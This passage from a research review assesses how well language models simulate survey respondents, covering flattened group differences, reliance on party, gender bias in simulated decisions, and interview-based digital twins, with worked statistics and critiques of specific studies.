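Simulated gaps between groups are sometimes too narrow. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared how differently homeowners and renters responded in an experiment on affordable housing. Among Republicans, the contrast was −0.335 for real people but −0.044 for Alibaba's model Qwen. Among independents, Qwen overstated the contrast, at −0.500 against −0.326. These errors partly cancelled, so the pooled result looked more accurate than the result for either group. In *Language models compress human preference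 geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) found that simulated participants' preferences varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as real ones. The main political divisions were still recognisable, since even a slight division stands out when people differ in little else.

Some reports of flattening rest on unfair comparisons. If a researcher gives every simulated member of a group the same persona, their answers can differ only through random sampling, whereas real members also differ in income, health and everything else the persona omits. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) simulated answers to a depression questionnaire this way and therefore does not compare their variance with that of real answers. Small groups of real people can also look uniform. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama gave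 more uniform answers on abortion within subgroups than respondents to the American National Election Studies did. But in 40% of the real survey's subgroups, more than 95% of members gave the same answer, perhaps because many subgroups contained only a few people.

### Party, and people who don't fit it

Simulations of Americans rely more on party than on any other label. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin compared models' answers to 30 policy questions from 2021 with those of about 17,700 people. The abstract of this unfinished draft gives the number of models as 18, but the tables list about 30. On every issue, the simulated answers depended heavily on the respondent's party, and there was much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately.

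This can go unnoticed in results for the whole sample. Gemini 3 Flash was among the most accurate models for the whole sample, with a median error of 6.7 points, but its median error was 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. Every model except GPT-5 mini had its largest error for Republicans. Shor and colleagues also used each person's 30 answers to place them on a left–right scale. All but one of the models they compared on this scale put the parties farther apart than they really are.

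If a simulation relies too much on party, it should do worst for people whose party is a poor guide to their views. The draft's claim about Black Republicans fits this, but its numbers are less clear. They come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for White Republicans, so the simulation was slightly more accurate for the rarer group. But it correctly predicted which side had a majority on 83% of issues for White Republicans and only 50% for Black Republicans, which is no better than chance.

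Both results could be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. An error of 27 points reverses the majority if it turns 45% support into 72%, but not if it turns 80% into 53%. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so chance also plays some part. Still, GPT-3.5 simulated Republicans of any race badly, and its results for Black Republicans were useless even for telling which side was ahead.

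The order of the details in a profile can also change the simulated results, though usually not by much. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 people with the details in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results were more than 10 points apart. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, for example, ranged from 21% to 41%. But these gaps are between the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation across orders was usually about 2 points, so two orders picked at random would typically differ by about that much. A researcher who fixes one order in advance therefore runs only a modest risk of getting an unusual result.

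Some of that spread might have appeared even with the order fixed, since models often answer differently when asked twice. When Chen and colleagues reran the same prompt on the two Claude models, 1% to 3% of answers on the American survey changed. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10%, and rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9%. So presentation still affects newer models' answers far more than chance explains.

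### Matching the answers but not the people

Over-determination also affects how closely a person's answers to different questions are related. Suppose a population has two equally large parties, party explains the same share *η*² of the variance in the answers to each of two questions, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. If the same party scores higher on both questions, the correlation between the answers equals *η*². Someone's view on guns is then a weak predictor of their view on taxes if *η*² is 10%, but a strong one if it is 67%.

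Suchecki and Florès found this kind of lockstep in their European data. They calculated the number of effective dimensions for the 15 questions, which would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. The number was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5 mini.

A simulation can match the population's percentages on every question even if no simulated person gives the same set of answers as a real person. For example, half of a population might answer yes to each of two questions, with every person giving the same answer to both. A simulation in which everyone answers yes to one question and no to the other can still produce 50% yes on each.

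Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised two measures to catch this. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated respondent, and take the distance that 95% of real people fall within. They then divide it by the same figure for each real person's nearest real neighbour:

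respondent coverage gap = *d*₉₅(real → simulated) / *d*₉₅(real → real).

A value of 1 means the simulated sample is as close to real people as a second human sample would be. A value above 1 means some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation. The other measure, the off-support ratio, compares each simulated respondent with the nearest real person and uses the same denominator. A value above 1 here means the simulation contains people with combinations of answers that hardly any real person gives.

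They tested six models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies. Each comparison used 100 simulated people and 100 real people who shared the same demographic traits. The table shows three of the models and two statistical methods that use no language model.

| | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
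|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

"Independent draws" picks each answer at random, in the proportions found among real people, without regard to the other answers, so it might produce someone who is devoutly religious and doesn't believe in God. Yet it covered real people better than all six language models. The Gaussian copula, which also reproduces how pairs of answers correlate, covered them better still.

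The comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people whose answers they were trying to match. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers adjusted the models' answers to each question to match the human proportions. All six models then did better than independent draws, but none did as well as the copula. Correcting a simulation one question at a time therefore removes only part of the error.

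Gemini and Llama have a coverage gap above 1 and an off-support ratio below 1. Their simulated people cluster around typical members of the group and leave out unusual ones, which Kumagae and Kaneko identify with flattening. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano is above 1 on both measures, which they identify with misportrayal. That conclusion seems hasty, because some members may well hold the views that outsiders expect of them. Noise can also push the off-support ratio above 1. Independent draws, which contain no stereotype, scored 1.08 on the election survey, and raising a model's temperature raised its ratio.

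Generating more simulated people is a poor remedy. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, independent draws reached a coverage gap of 1.00 on the values survey. The three language models tested at that size still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13, and the researchers roughly extrapolated that they would need at least 500,000 respondents per group to reach 1. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly covered people somewhat better than smaller models in the same families, but their respondents clustered closer to the typical member. Coverage improved for every model on both surveys when the prompt included all the answers a simulated person had already given, instead of at most three, though no model did as well as the copula.

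## Gender in simulated answers and decisions

Simulated women and men usually differ in age, job and many other traits, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of gender on a model's output. A cleaner test changes nothing in the prompt except the gender of either the character the model plays or the person that character deals with. Any consistent change in the output then comes from gender alone.

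The change in a model's answers when the simulated person's gender is swapped isn't directly comparable with the gap between women and men in a survey. Part of the survey gap comes from average differences between real women and men in pay, occupation and party. An accurate simulation's answers could therefore change less than the survey gap would suggest.

These experiments have found that some models invent disagreements between women and men, and some leave out sexist opinions that real people hold. One model can make both errors.

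### How much money agents send to women and men

The trust game is a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player, the trustor, receives $10 and may send any part of it to another player, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. If the trustor sends $6, the trustee receives $18. The trustee could keep it all or return $9, which would leave the trustor with $13. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust.

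In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and other models play the trustor. Each model played 53 characters that GPT-4 had written, such as a 28-year-old software engineer in New York. To vary the trustee's gender, the researchers replaced "player" with "male player" or "female player" throughout the prompt.

Most of the models sent more money to women. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more to female players than it did when the prompt mentioned no gender, and $0.21 less to male players. The gap of $0.76 is about a ninth of the roughly $6.90 it normally sent.

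GPT-4 may send women more money out of generosity rather than trust. In a variant of the trust game called the dictator game, the trustee can't give anything back, so nobody has a selfish reason to send money. People sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, which suggests that $2.40 depended on hope of a return. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, a difference of only $0.60, so most of its money looks like a gift. Playing the dictator game with "male" and "female" players would help to show whether the extra money for women is also a gift.

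The $0.60 difference was only just statistically significant, and the gender gap is not much larger, so the gap could be due to chance, though this is unlikely. Another problem is that the revised prompt mentions the "male player" six times, which makes the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious. It also begins by pairing the character with "another male player", which implies that the character is male, even when the persona is a woman called Emily.

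Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4's overall play with people's, but not its treatment of women and men. The trustee's gender affected how much money GPT-4 sent, but without that comparison we can't tell whether this is simulation bias. If people also send $0.76 more to women than to men, GPT-4 simulated them correctly.

### Women and men who disagree about circles

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) avoided this problem in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* by including questions on which women and men should agree. Their setting was fact-checking. Fact-checkers can't investigate every dubious claim online, so they prioritize claims that could harm particular groups. Simulated women and men might help them judge that harm.

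The researchers had models rate 160 claims while playing a woman or a man. Some were check items of the kind survey designers use to catch inattentive respondents. These were harmless and plainly true or false, such as "A circle is round". Others concerned abortion, on which the researchers expected women and men to differ.

For each claim *c*, the disagreement is the difference between two average ratings,

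*D*(*c*) = average for women − average for men,

and the researchers averaged *D* over all the claims on a topic. To see whether chance could explain a gap, they pooled the women's and men's ratings, drew new "women" and "men" from the pool 10,000 times, and counted how often these random groups differed by more than the original ones. The table gives the size of the gap in points on the rating scale. The figures for people follow from the differences that the researchers report between the models and a small human sample.

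| | Check items | Claims about abortion |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 0 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Titan Text Premier | 0.19 | 0.30 |

On the check items, the gaps for the three versions of GPT-3.5 and for Titan, an Amazon model, were too large to put down to chance. The simulated women accepted that circles are round, but they rated such claims as slightly more harmful than the simulated men did. The gaps should be zero, though they are small and are averages over all the check items.

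GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral made the opposite error. They passed the check items, but the women and men they simulated hardly differed on abortion, where real women were clearly more concerned than men. Neumann and colleagues suggest that this may be a hidden form of refusal, in which a model answers the question without showing the genders disagreeing. A fact-checker who relied on these models could overlook claims that particularly worry women.

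All seven models are old now, but the changes between versions of GPT-3.5 are still a useful warning. Its gender gap on abortion roughly halved between June and November 2023, as the simulated men's ratings shifted by 1.25 points while the women's barely moved. Nothing suggests that real men's views changed in those months, but a researcher who ran the same simulation before and after the update could easily have reported that men's and women's views were converging.

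The researchers also asked four of the models for a neutral or average view, which should fall between the women's view and the men's. It did so in only 20% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic. This figure may overstate the problem, because some of the failures occurred when the simulated women and men barely disagreed. On abortion, for example, Llama 3's women and men were only 0.06 points apart, so a neutral answer had almost no room to fall between them.

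A much larger test from August 2026 found that gender had little effect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item questionnaire about attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. They then changed one fact in a profile and repeated the questionnaire. The results are in standard deviations of the human answers:

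| Fact changed | Shift in the models' answers | Difference among real employees |
|---|---|---|
| Job role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | No clear difference |

If two equally large groups differ by 0.06 standard deviations, group membership explains about 0.1% of the variation in their answers, so these models did not produce caricatures of women or men. The human benchmark is weak, because only 24% of the 263 employees were men, and a sample like this would usually miss a difference smaller than 0.45 standard deviations. But it gives no reason to think the models' answers should have differed more by gender.

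Better models may partly explain the improvement since 2023, but the tests also differ in other ways. The Lithuanian profiles included facts about each person's job, so the model had less to infer from gender. Work engagement is also not an obviously gendered topic, so the result is weak evidence of how well models simulate answers about abortion.

### Decisions by invented women and men

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025), the models supplied the rest of the profile, and the gender gaps were larger. Six models wrote 100 personas for each gender in each scenario, then made a decision as each persona. The decisions were whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest despite a safety warning, share an article attacking a political opponent, or train as an astronaut instead of a plumber.

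The researchers measured bias by the demographic parity difference, which is the highest rate of choosing an option in any group minus the lowest. If 90% of women, 80% of non-binary people and 60% of men evacuate, the difference is 30 percentage points. GPT-4o's choices differed significantly by gender in every scenario except the choice of career, where 91% of personas chose to be astronauts. With 100 personas per gender, chance could produce a gap of up to about 10 points in that scenario, so any real difference in career choice was probably modest.

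When the researchers described someone who had made one of these choices and asked GPT-4o to guess the person's gender, it showed no significant bias in any scenario. Direct questioning is therefore a poor way to check whether a model will treat simulated women and men differently.

From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, OpenAI's models became less biased in their answers to direct questions but more biased in their decisions. These results cover race and politics as well as gender. Most GPT-3 agents made the same choice whatever their persona, so their decisions couldn't reflect stereotypes about it. GPT-3's lower bias in decisions therefore doesn't mean it was the better simulator.

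This seems to conflict with the circle test, in which the newer models had the smaller gender gaps, but the personas probably explain the difference. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a name and a gender, or a persona written without reference to the scenario, the gender gap in evacuation disappeared. It appeared only when they had asked the model to include in the persona how likely the person would be to evacuate. Those personas partly determined each character's decision before the flood warning arrived, so the experiment tests the stereotypes that a model writes into a profile more than how it treats a gender label.

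The personas also made the results inconsistent. On average, 73% of the agents with an assigned gender evacuated, compared with 39% of those with an assigned political ideology. For the choice of astronaut, the figures were 91% and 32%. Each agent acted as though its one assigned label was its whole identity, but real people have both a gender and political views, so no realistic population could fit both sets of results.

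To compare the gaps with those among real people, the researchers searched for studies of how groups differ in these decisions. They kept 47 studies and drew from them six predictions, each supported by more than one study. GPT-4o's agents matched the direction of all six, two of which concern gender.

The better-supported prediction is that women evacuate more often than men. Sixteen of the simulated women mentioned children or pets when explaining their decision, compared with two of the men. Caring for others is also among the reasons that researchers give for the real difference. The other prediction is that men are more likely than women to choose astronaut over plumber. It rests on studies of medical students and school subjects, although plumbing is an overwhelmingly male trade. The researchers count it as a match even though GPT-4o's gender gap on that choice was not significant.

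In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the simulated gaps as "markedly amplified" compared with real ones, but their methods don't support this. They explain that they could compare only the directions of the gaps, because nobody had put the same choices to people under the same conditions. Some amplification is easy to believe, since in one scenario 99 of 100 Asian personas obeyed the warning and none of the Black personas did. For gender, the evidence shows that GPT-4o got the direction of the gap in evacuation right, but not that it exaggerated the gap.

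An earlier study found stereotypes in how models speak for women and men. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer five common interview questions for applicants to 60 jobs, changing the applicant's name and pronouns. They compared the answers using a program that counts types of words. The men's answers were longer and had more language about risk and achievement, while the women's had more about emotions and other people. The pattern was similar in all three models, even in answers about the applicant's weaknesses, which the models tended to turn into strengths. Kong and colleagues did not collect answers from real applicants, whose language may also differ by gender, so they could not measure how far the models' answers departed from reality.

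### Sexist opinions that disappear

A simulation can also be less sexist than the people it represents. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models predict how 100 participants in the World Values Survey had answered 16 questions. One participant, a man born in the 1970s with a middling level of education, agreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. His simulated counterpart strongly disagreed, explaining that he valued education equally for both "despite past societal norms favoring boys".

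The researchers then had the model write down opinions that might go with each of the man's characteristics before it answered. For "male", it wrote that boys benefit more from university because of what society expects of them. For his education, it wrote that university matters equally for both. Although it had produced the sexist opinion, the model resolved the conflict in favour of equality and disagreed again, but less strongly.

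Yu and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is plausible, but they did not test a model without this training, and there is another explanation. If 30% of men with a given profile agree with a sexist statement, a model that must give one answer will be right most often if it always disagrees, and a sample of such men simulated this way will contain no sexism. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, sampling at the study's temperature of 0.7 lowers the 30% to 23%.

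The same paper has an example of the opposite error. A Protestant woman with little education agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work, and the simulated woman strongly agreed. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that models might exaggerate traditional views that are inoffensive, such as praise for housewives, and understate those that are offensive, such as the claim that girls need university less.

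*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) examines how models answer when they aren't playing anyone in particular. The researchers put questions from the World Values Survey to four models without assigning a gender, and compared how common each chosen answer was among about 46,000 men and 51,000 women. All four models leaned towards women's answers, but only GPT-4o mini's lean was statistically significant, and it was tiny. On average, the answers it chose were about 5% more common among women, as when 42% of women and 40% of men give the same answer.

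The models' default is therefore not a woman's point of view. On abortion, for example, their answers were more permissive than those of either sex worldwide. A simulation that drifts towards this default will understate sexism among women as well as men.

The best evidence that later training contributes comes from *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). It reports experiments with vignettes, short descriptions of a person or situation in which the researchers vary details such as gender, race or religion. Human respondents mostly showed the expected biases against marginalised groups. Eleven models often favoured those groups instead, and the tendency was stronger in instruction-tuned versions. The researchers suspect that this reflects a form of social desirability bias rather than a true preference for these groups.

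The results for gender alone are less consistent. In an experiment on discrimination against LGBTQI+ people, being female had a coefficient of 0.09 in the human data. Instruction tuning raised this coefficient in two of the five models that had both tuned and untuned versions, and lowered it in the other three. None of the tuned versions exceeded the human figure, and two were close to zero.

If a model has learned sexist opinions but leaves them out of its answers, different wording might bring them out. Survey researchers have long asked embarrassing questions in a neutral form, or asked what other people think. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tests such wordings on models. But these wordings could also make a model attribute prejudice to people who have none, so researchers would still need human answers to check whether the wording had gone too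 far.

### Why one correction cannot fix both errors

The two errors can occur together because they can have different causes. A model may associate too much with the words "man" and "woman", which widens the gap between them on any question. Separately, its training may make certain answers rare for everybody. Suppose that a model triples every gender gap, and that training then removes nine in ten of its sexist answers:

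| | Real men | Real women | Simulated men | Simulated women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys action films | 55% | 45% | 65% | 35% |
| Thinks university matters more for boys | 30% | 20% | 4% | 1% |

The real gender gap is 10 points on both questions. The simulated gap is 30 points on films and 3 points on university. Dividing every simulated gap by three corrects the gap on films but shrinks the gap on university to 1 point. Adding back 22.5 points of missing sexism for each gender corrects the overall figure on university but leaves the gap at 3 points.

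On the question about university, the model exaggerates the difference between men and women by one measure and understates it by another. Simulated men are four times as likely as simulated women to agree, whereas real men are only one and a half times as likely as real women. But the gap in percentage points is smaller in the simulated answers than in the real ones.

Real models can overstate some gender gaps and understate others. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 overstated the gap by about half a point on entertainment and on health and science, and understated it by 0.72 points on LGBTQ issues and 0.56 on illegal immigration. Titan's gap on abortion was less than a third of the human one, so a researcher might multiply its gaps by 3.2 to correct them. But that would also increase the false gap it shows on the check items from 0.19 points to 0.6.

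More information about the simulated person doesn't reliably help either, because the model may give it too much weight. Chen and colleagues found this with political views and attitudes to gender roles. A simulation could then have about the right amount of sexism overall but attribute nearly all of it to conservatives.

### Non-binary people

Very little of this evidence covers non-binary people. Neumann and colleagues compared only women and men, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues and Kong and colleagues also compared only these two groups. Li and colleagues included non-binary personas, and with GPT-4o these evacuated more often than the male ones. But none of their six real-world predictions concerns non-binary people, so it is not known whether the result is accurate. The main evidence still comes from the studies of written answers, which found that several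 models made non-binary people sound alike or more like outsiders' descriptions of them.

Simulations of non-binary people are hard to check because there are too few human answers to compare them with. To estimate a group's opinion with a standard error of 3 points, a researcher needs up to about 280 of its members. If 1% of the population is non-binary, a general survey would have to reach about 28,000 people to include that many. Recruiting non-binary people directly is far cheaper, and Wang and colleagues recruited 100 this way for their study of written answers. With a sample of that size, the standard error is up to 5 points, so researchers can detect a large error in a simulation but not a gap as small as many of those between real women and men.

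## Copies of particular people

A model should have to guess much less when it plays a digital twin than when it plays a one-line persona. Someone who has talked for two hours about her divorce, her church and her job has already revealed many of the views a model would otherwise infer from her gender or race. Such detail helps models predict people's social and political attitudes, but on unfamiliar questions it has added little to what a few demographic facts provide.

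### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for an unrelated project and added its own follow-up questions. The script began with the person's life story and moved on to topics such as race and policing. Participants said an average of about 6,500 words each. To simulate a participant's answers to new questions, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into the prompt and told GPT-4o to answer as that person.

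The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did all of this again, so the researchers could see how often people repeat their own answers.

The twins matched 69% of people's answers on the General Social Survey, and people matched 81% of their own answers when they retook it. The researchers scored each twin by dividing its accuracy by its person's consistency, and the average score was 85%. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, and twins built from a short paragraph the person had written scored 70%. Twins still scored 79% when 80% of each interview transcript was deleted. They scored 83% when a model's bullet-point summary replaced the transcript, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said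 it.

### What 85% means

The ratio is called relative or normalised accuracy. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its accuracy is 68% and its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because a twin can hardly be expected to predict answers that the woman changes.

But the scale does not start at zero. In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper and reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The table's accuracy figures come from that version, in which people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. The other two columns are calculated from those figures.

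| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

A program that gives everybody the same answers has a relative accuracy of 75%, so the last column measures how far each twin gets from that baseline towards people's own consistency. The twin based on an interview gets halfway, while the one based on demographics gets only a twentieth of the way. Ku and colleagues found much the same in Taiwan, where predictions from demographic facts were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer.

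A relative accuracy of 100% doesn't mean a perfect copy either. A woman who is undecided about a question might say yes 80% of the time. Two of her answers would then agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a twin that always says yes would match her 80% of the time. The twin's relative accuracy would be 80/68, or 118%, even though it doesn't reproduce her indecision.

Several of the researchers have a financial interest in twins. Three of them founded Simile, the company working with Gallup, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

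### Gaps between groups

In *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals' personalities with impressive accuracy*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, Joon Sung Park says that models given interviews "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often". The evidence in the 2024 paper is a comparison of accuracy between groups. For each way of dividing people, the researchers subtracted the lowest group's accuracy score from the highest group's.

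| Gap between best and worst group | Demographics only | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology, survey accuracy | 12.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Race, survey accuracy | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Political ideology, personality correlation | 0.165 | 0.063 |
| Race, personality correlation | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Gender gaps were small with either kind of prompt, and the interviews hardly changed them.

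The political result is the most convincing, because interviews removed more than a third of a large gap in survey accuracy, though nearly 8 points remained. The racial gap was small to begin with, and some of it may be noise. The sample included only 53 Asian participants, and accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points across individuals, so the Asian average alone has a standard error of 6/√53, or about 0.8 points. A gap of about a point between the best and worst of several groups could easily arise by chance.

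A model that stereotyped Black and White participants to the same degree would also show no gap in accuracy between them. The large gain in accuracy from adding interviews to demographics is better evidence for Park's claim, because a twin relying only on group membership could not achieve it.

The sample includes too few of the people whom other simulations portray worst. Only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, so the study is weak evidence about twins of the least educated people.

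### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), a team based mostly at Columbia University, ran a harsher test in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and susceptibility to well-known biases. They put all of a person's answers into the prompt and had GPT-4.1 play that person. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

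The researchers registered the studies, the outcomes and their main measure, correlation, before collecting the data, so they could not pick out flattering or damaging results afterwards. They later added a measure of accuracy, which is one minus the average miss as a fraction of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 7, an average miss of one point gives an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
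|---|---|---|
| None, and answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation in the second row is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which gave the model something to respond to.)

The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that chance could explain. It did improve the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197, but both figures are low. If answers follow a bell curve, the probability that a twin correctly tells which of two people scored higher is

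1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

where *r* is the correlation. This comes to 56% with the full answers and 55% with demographics alone, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, but ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero produced the highest correlation, 0.232. When the study appeared in September 2026, Gupta reported for Science News that twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they copy (*AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, 2026).

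### Accurate answers, weak distinctions

The same system can have an accuracy of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2. In the invented example below, two people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and their twins give the same answers as each other.

| | Ann | Ben | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing is wrong | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I enjoy gardening | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| I trust strangers | 1 | 3 | 2 |

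The twins are never off by more than a point, and their accuracy is 0.86. Across the three questions, Ann's answers correlate with her twin's at 0.95, and Ben's with his twin's at 0.92. But the two twins give the same answer to each question, so they don't show how Ann differs from Ben, including which of them is the keener gardener. All of their accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer each question.

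This explains part of the contrast between the two studies. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, which gives Ann and Ben's twins scores above 0.9. The Columbia team calculated them across people for each question, which gives the same twins a score of zero. A company that wants to know which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people.

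Correlation can also improve much more than accuracy. In one of the 19 studies, people rated how little control they felt they had. The full answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins can rank people correctly and still miss each person's answer by a point. If two people answer 2 and 4, demographic twins that both answer 3 and full twins that answer 3 and 5 are all off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

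The choice of questions matters too. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics and race, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the preprint of the Columbia study, Peng, Gui and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't judge how far Park's interviews and test questions overlapped. In their revision, Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were nearly duplicates. The interviews still helped a great deal, so they did more than supply the answers directly. But they helped far less when the task had little to do with the conversation. In the 2024 paper, the interviews didn't significantly change the size of the twins' errors in the economic games.

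Much of the difficulty comes from the people and the questions rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers plus up to 650 real responses to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation that this model reached with about 180 responses, without being given any responses to the new questions. That makes them useful to a researcher who has no responses, but even a much better language model may find little more in these data. An interview may give it more information about a person than answers to standard questionnaires do.

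The twins were not much better at estimating averages. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the real average, which the researchers compare to the error from polling ten people. The twins that the Pew Research Center used to estimate public opinion also did poorly.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five ways the twins distort people. They did not plan these analyses in advance, and the evidence is stronger for some distortions than for others.

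They call one of them insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins are too much alike. Even though the model had 500 answers about each person, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without any information about the person (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own answers (0.252).

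The case for stereotyping is weaker. The full twins' answers were only 0.132 from those of twins with demographics alone, and the researchers conclude that the full twins rely heavily on demographics. However, a perfect predictor without any stereotypes would give a similar result. Suppose that the best possible predictions from all 500 answers have a correlation of 0.29 with people's real answers, and the best possible predictions from demographics have one of 0.15. The typical distance from the full prediction to the real answer is then

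√(1 − 0.29²) = 0.96 standard deviations,

and from the full prediction to the demographic prediction it is

√(0.29² − 0.15²) = 0.25.

Much of what people answer is unpredictable, so any two sensible predictions will be closer to each other than to the real answers. The small gain in accuracy over demographics isn't conclusive either, because the statistical model trained on real responses also gained little accuracy from the extra answers. Park and colleagues got the opposite result when they looked for stereotyping in their revised twins. That is encouraging, though it may be partly because answers to their survey questions are much easier to predict.

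Representation bias means that the twins are more accurate for some people than for others. They were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Some of the advantage for moderates may be automatic. If a twin's answers cluster around the middle of a seven-point scale, they will be off by only a point or so for a person who answers 4 or 5, but by about three points for a person who answers 1 or 7. This clustering does not as easily explain the higher accuracy for richer and better-educated people. That pattern also matches the errors Ratto found in synthetic polls, which suggests that adding detail about individuals does not remove the problem.

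The researchers class the twins' leanings towards trust in people and in technology as ideological biases. Compared with the people they copied, the twins were more likely to believe that people are fair, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. A shift like this affects every twin, but it causes the largest errors for groups whose real views are furthest from it. A firm that used twins to learn whether older applicants would object to an automated interview might underestimate their objections.

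The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to give it even when the people they copied did not know it. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular. They did strongly favour the preselected option in a famous experiment on defaults, though not in an unpublished one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment. If twins always answer correctly, they will least resemble the people who know least about a subject, which may contribute to their lower accuracy for people with less education. Richer information did not solve this problem for Park and colleagues, whose revised twins still played the economic games too rationally.

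The twins' answers also correlated less with their originals' answers on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable, and the twins seemed to favor the respectable answer. A sexist man's twin may therefore give less sexist answers than he would, even when its prompt contains hundreds of facts about him.

### Whom a demographic label helps

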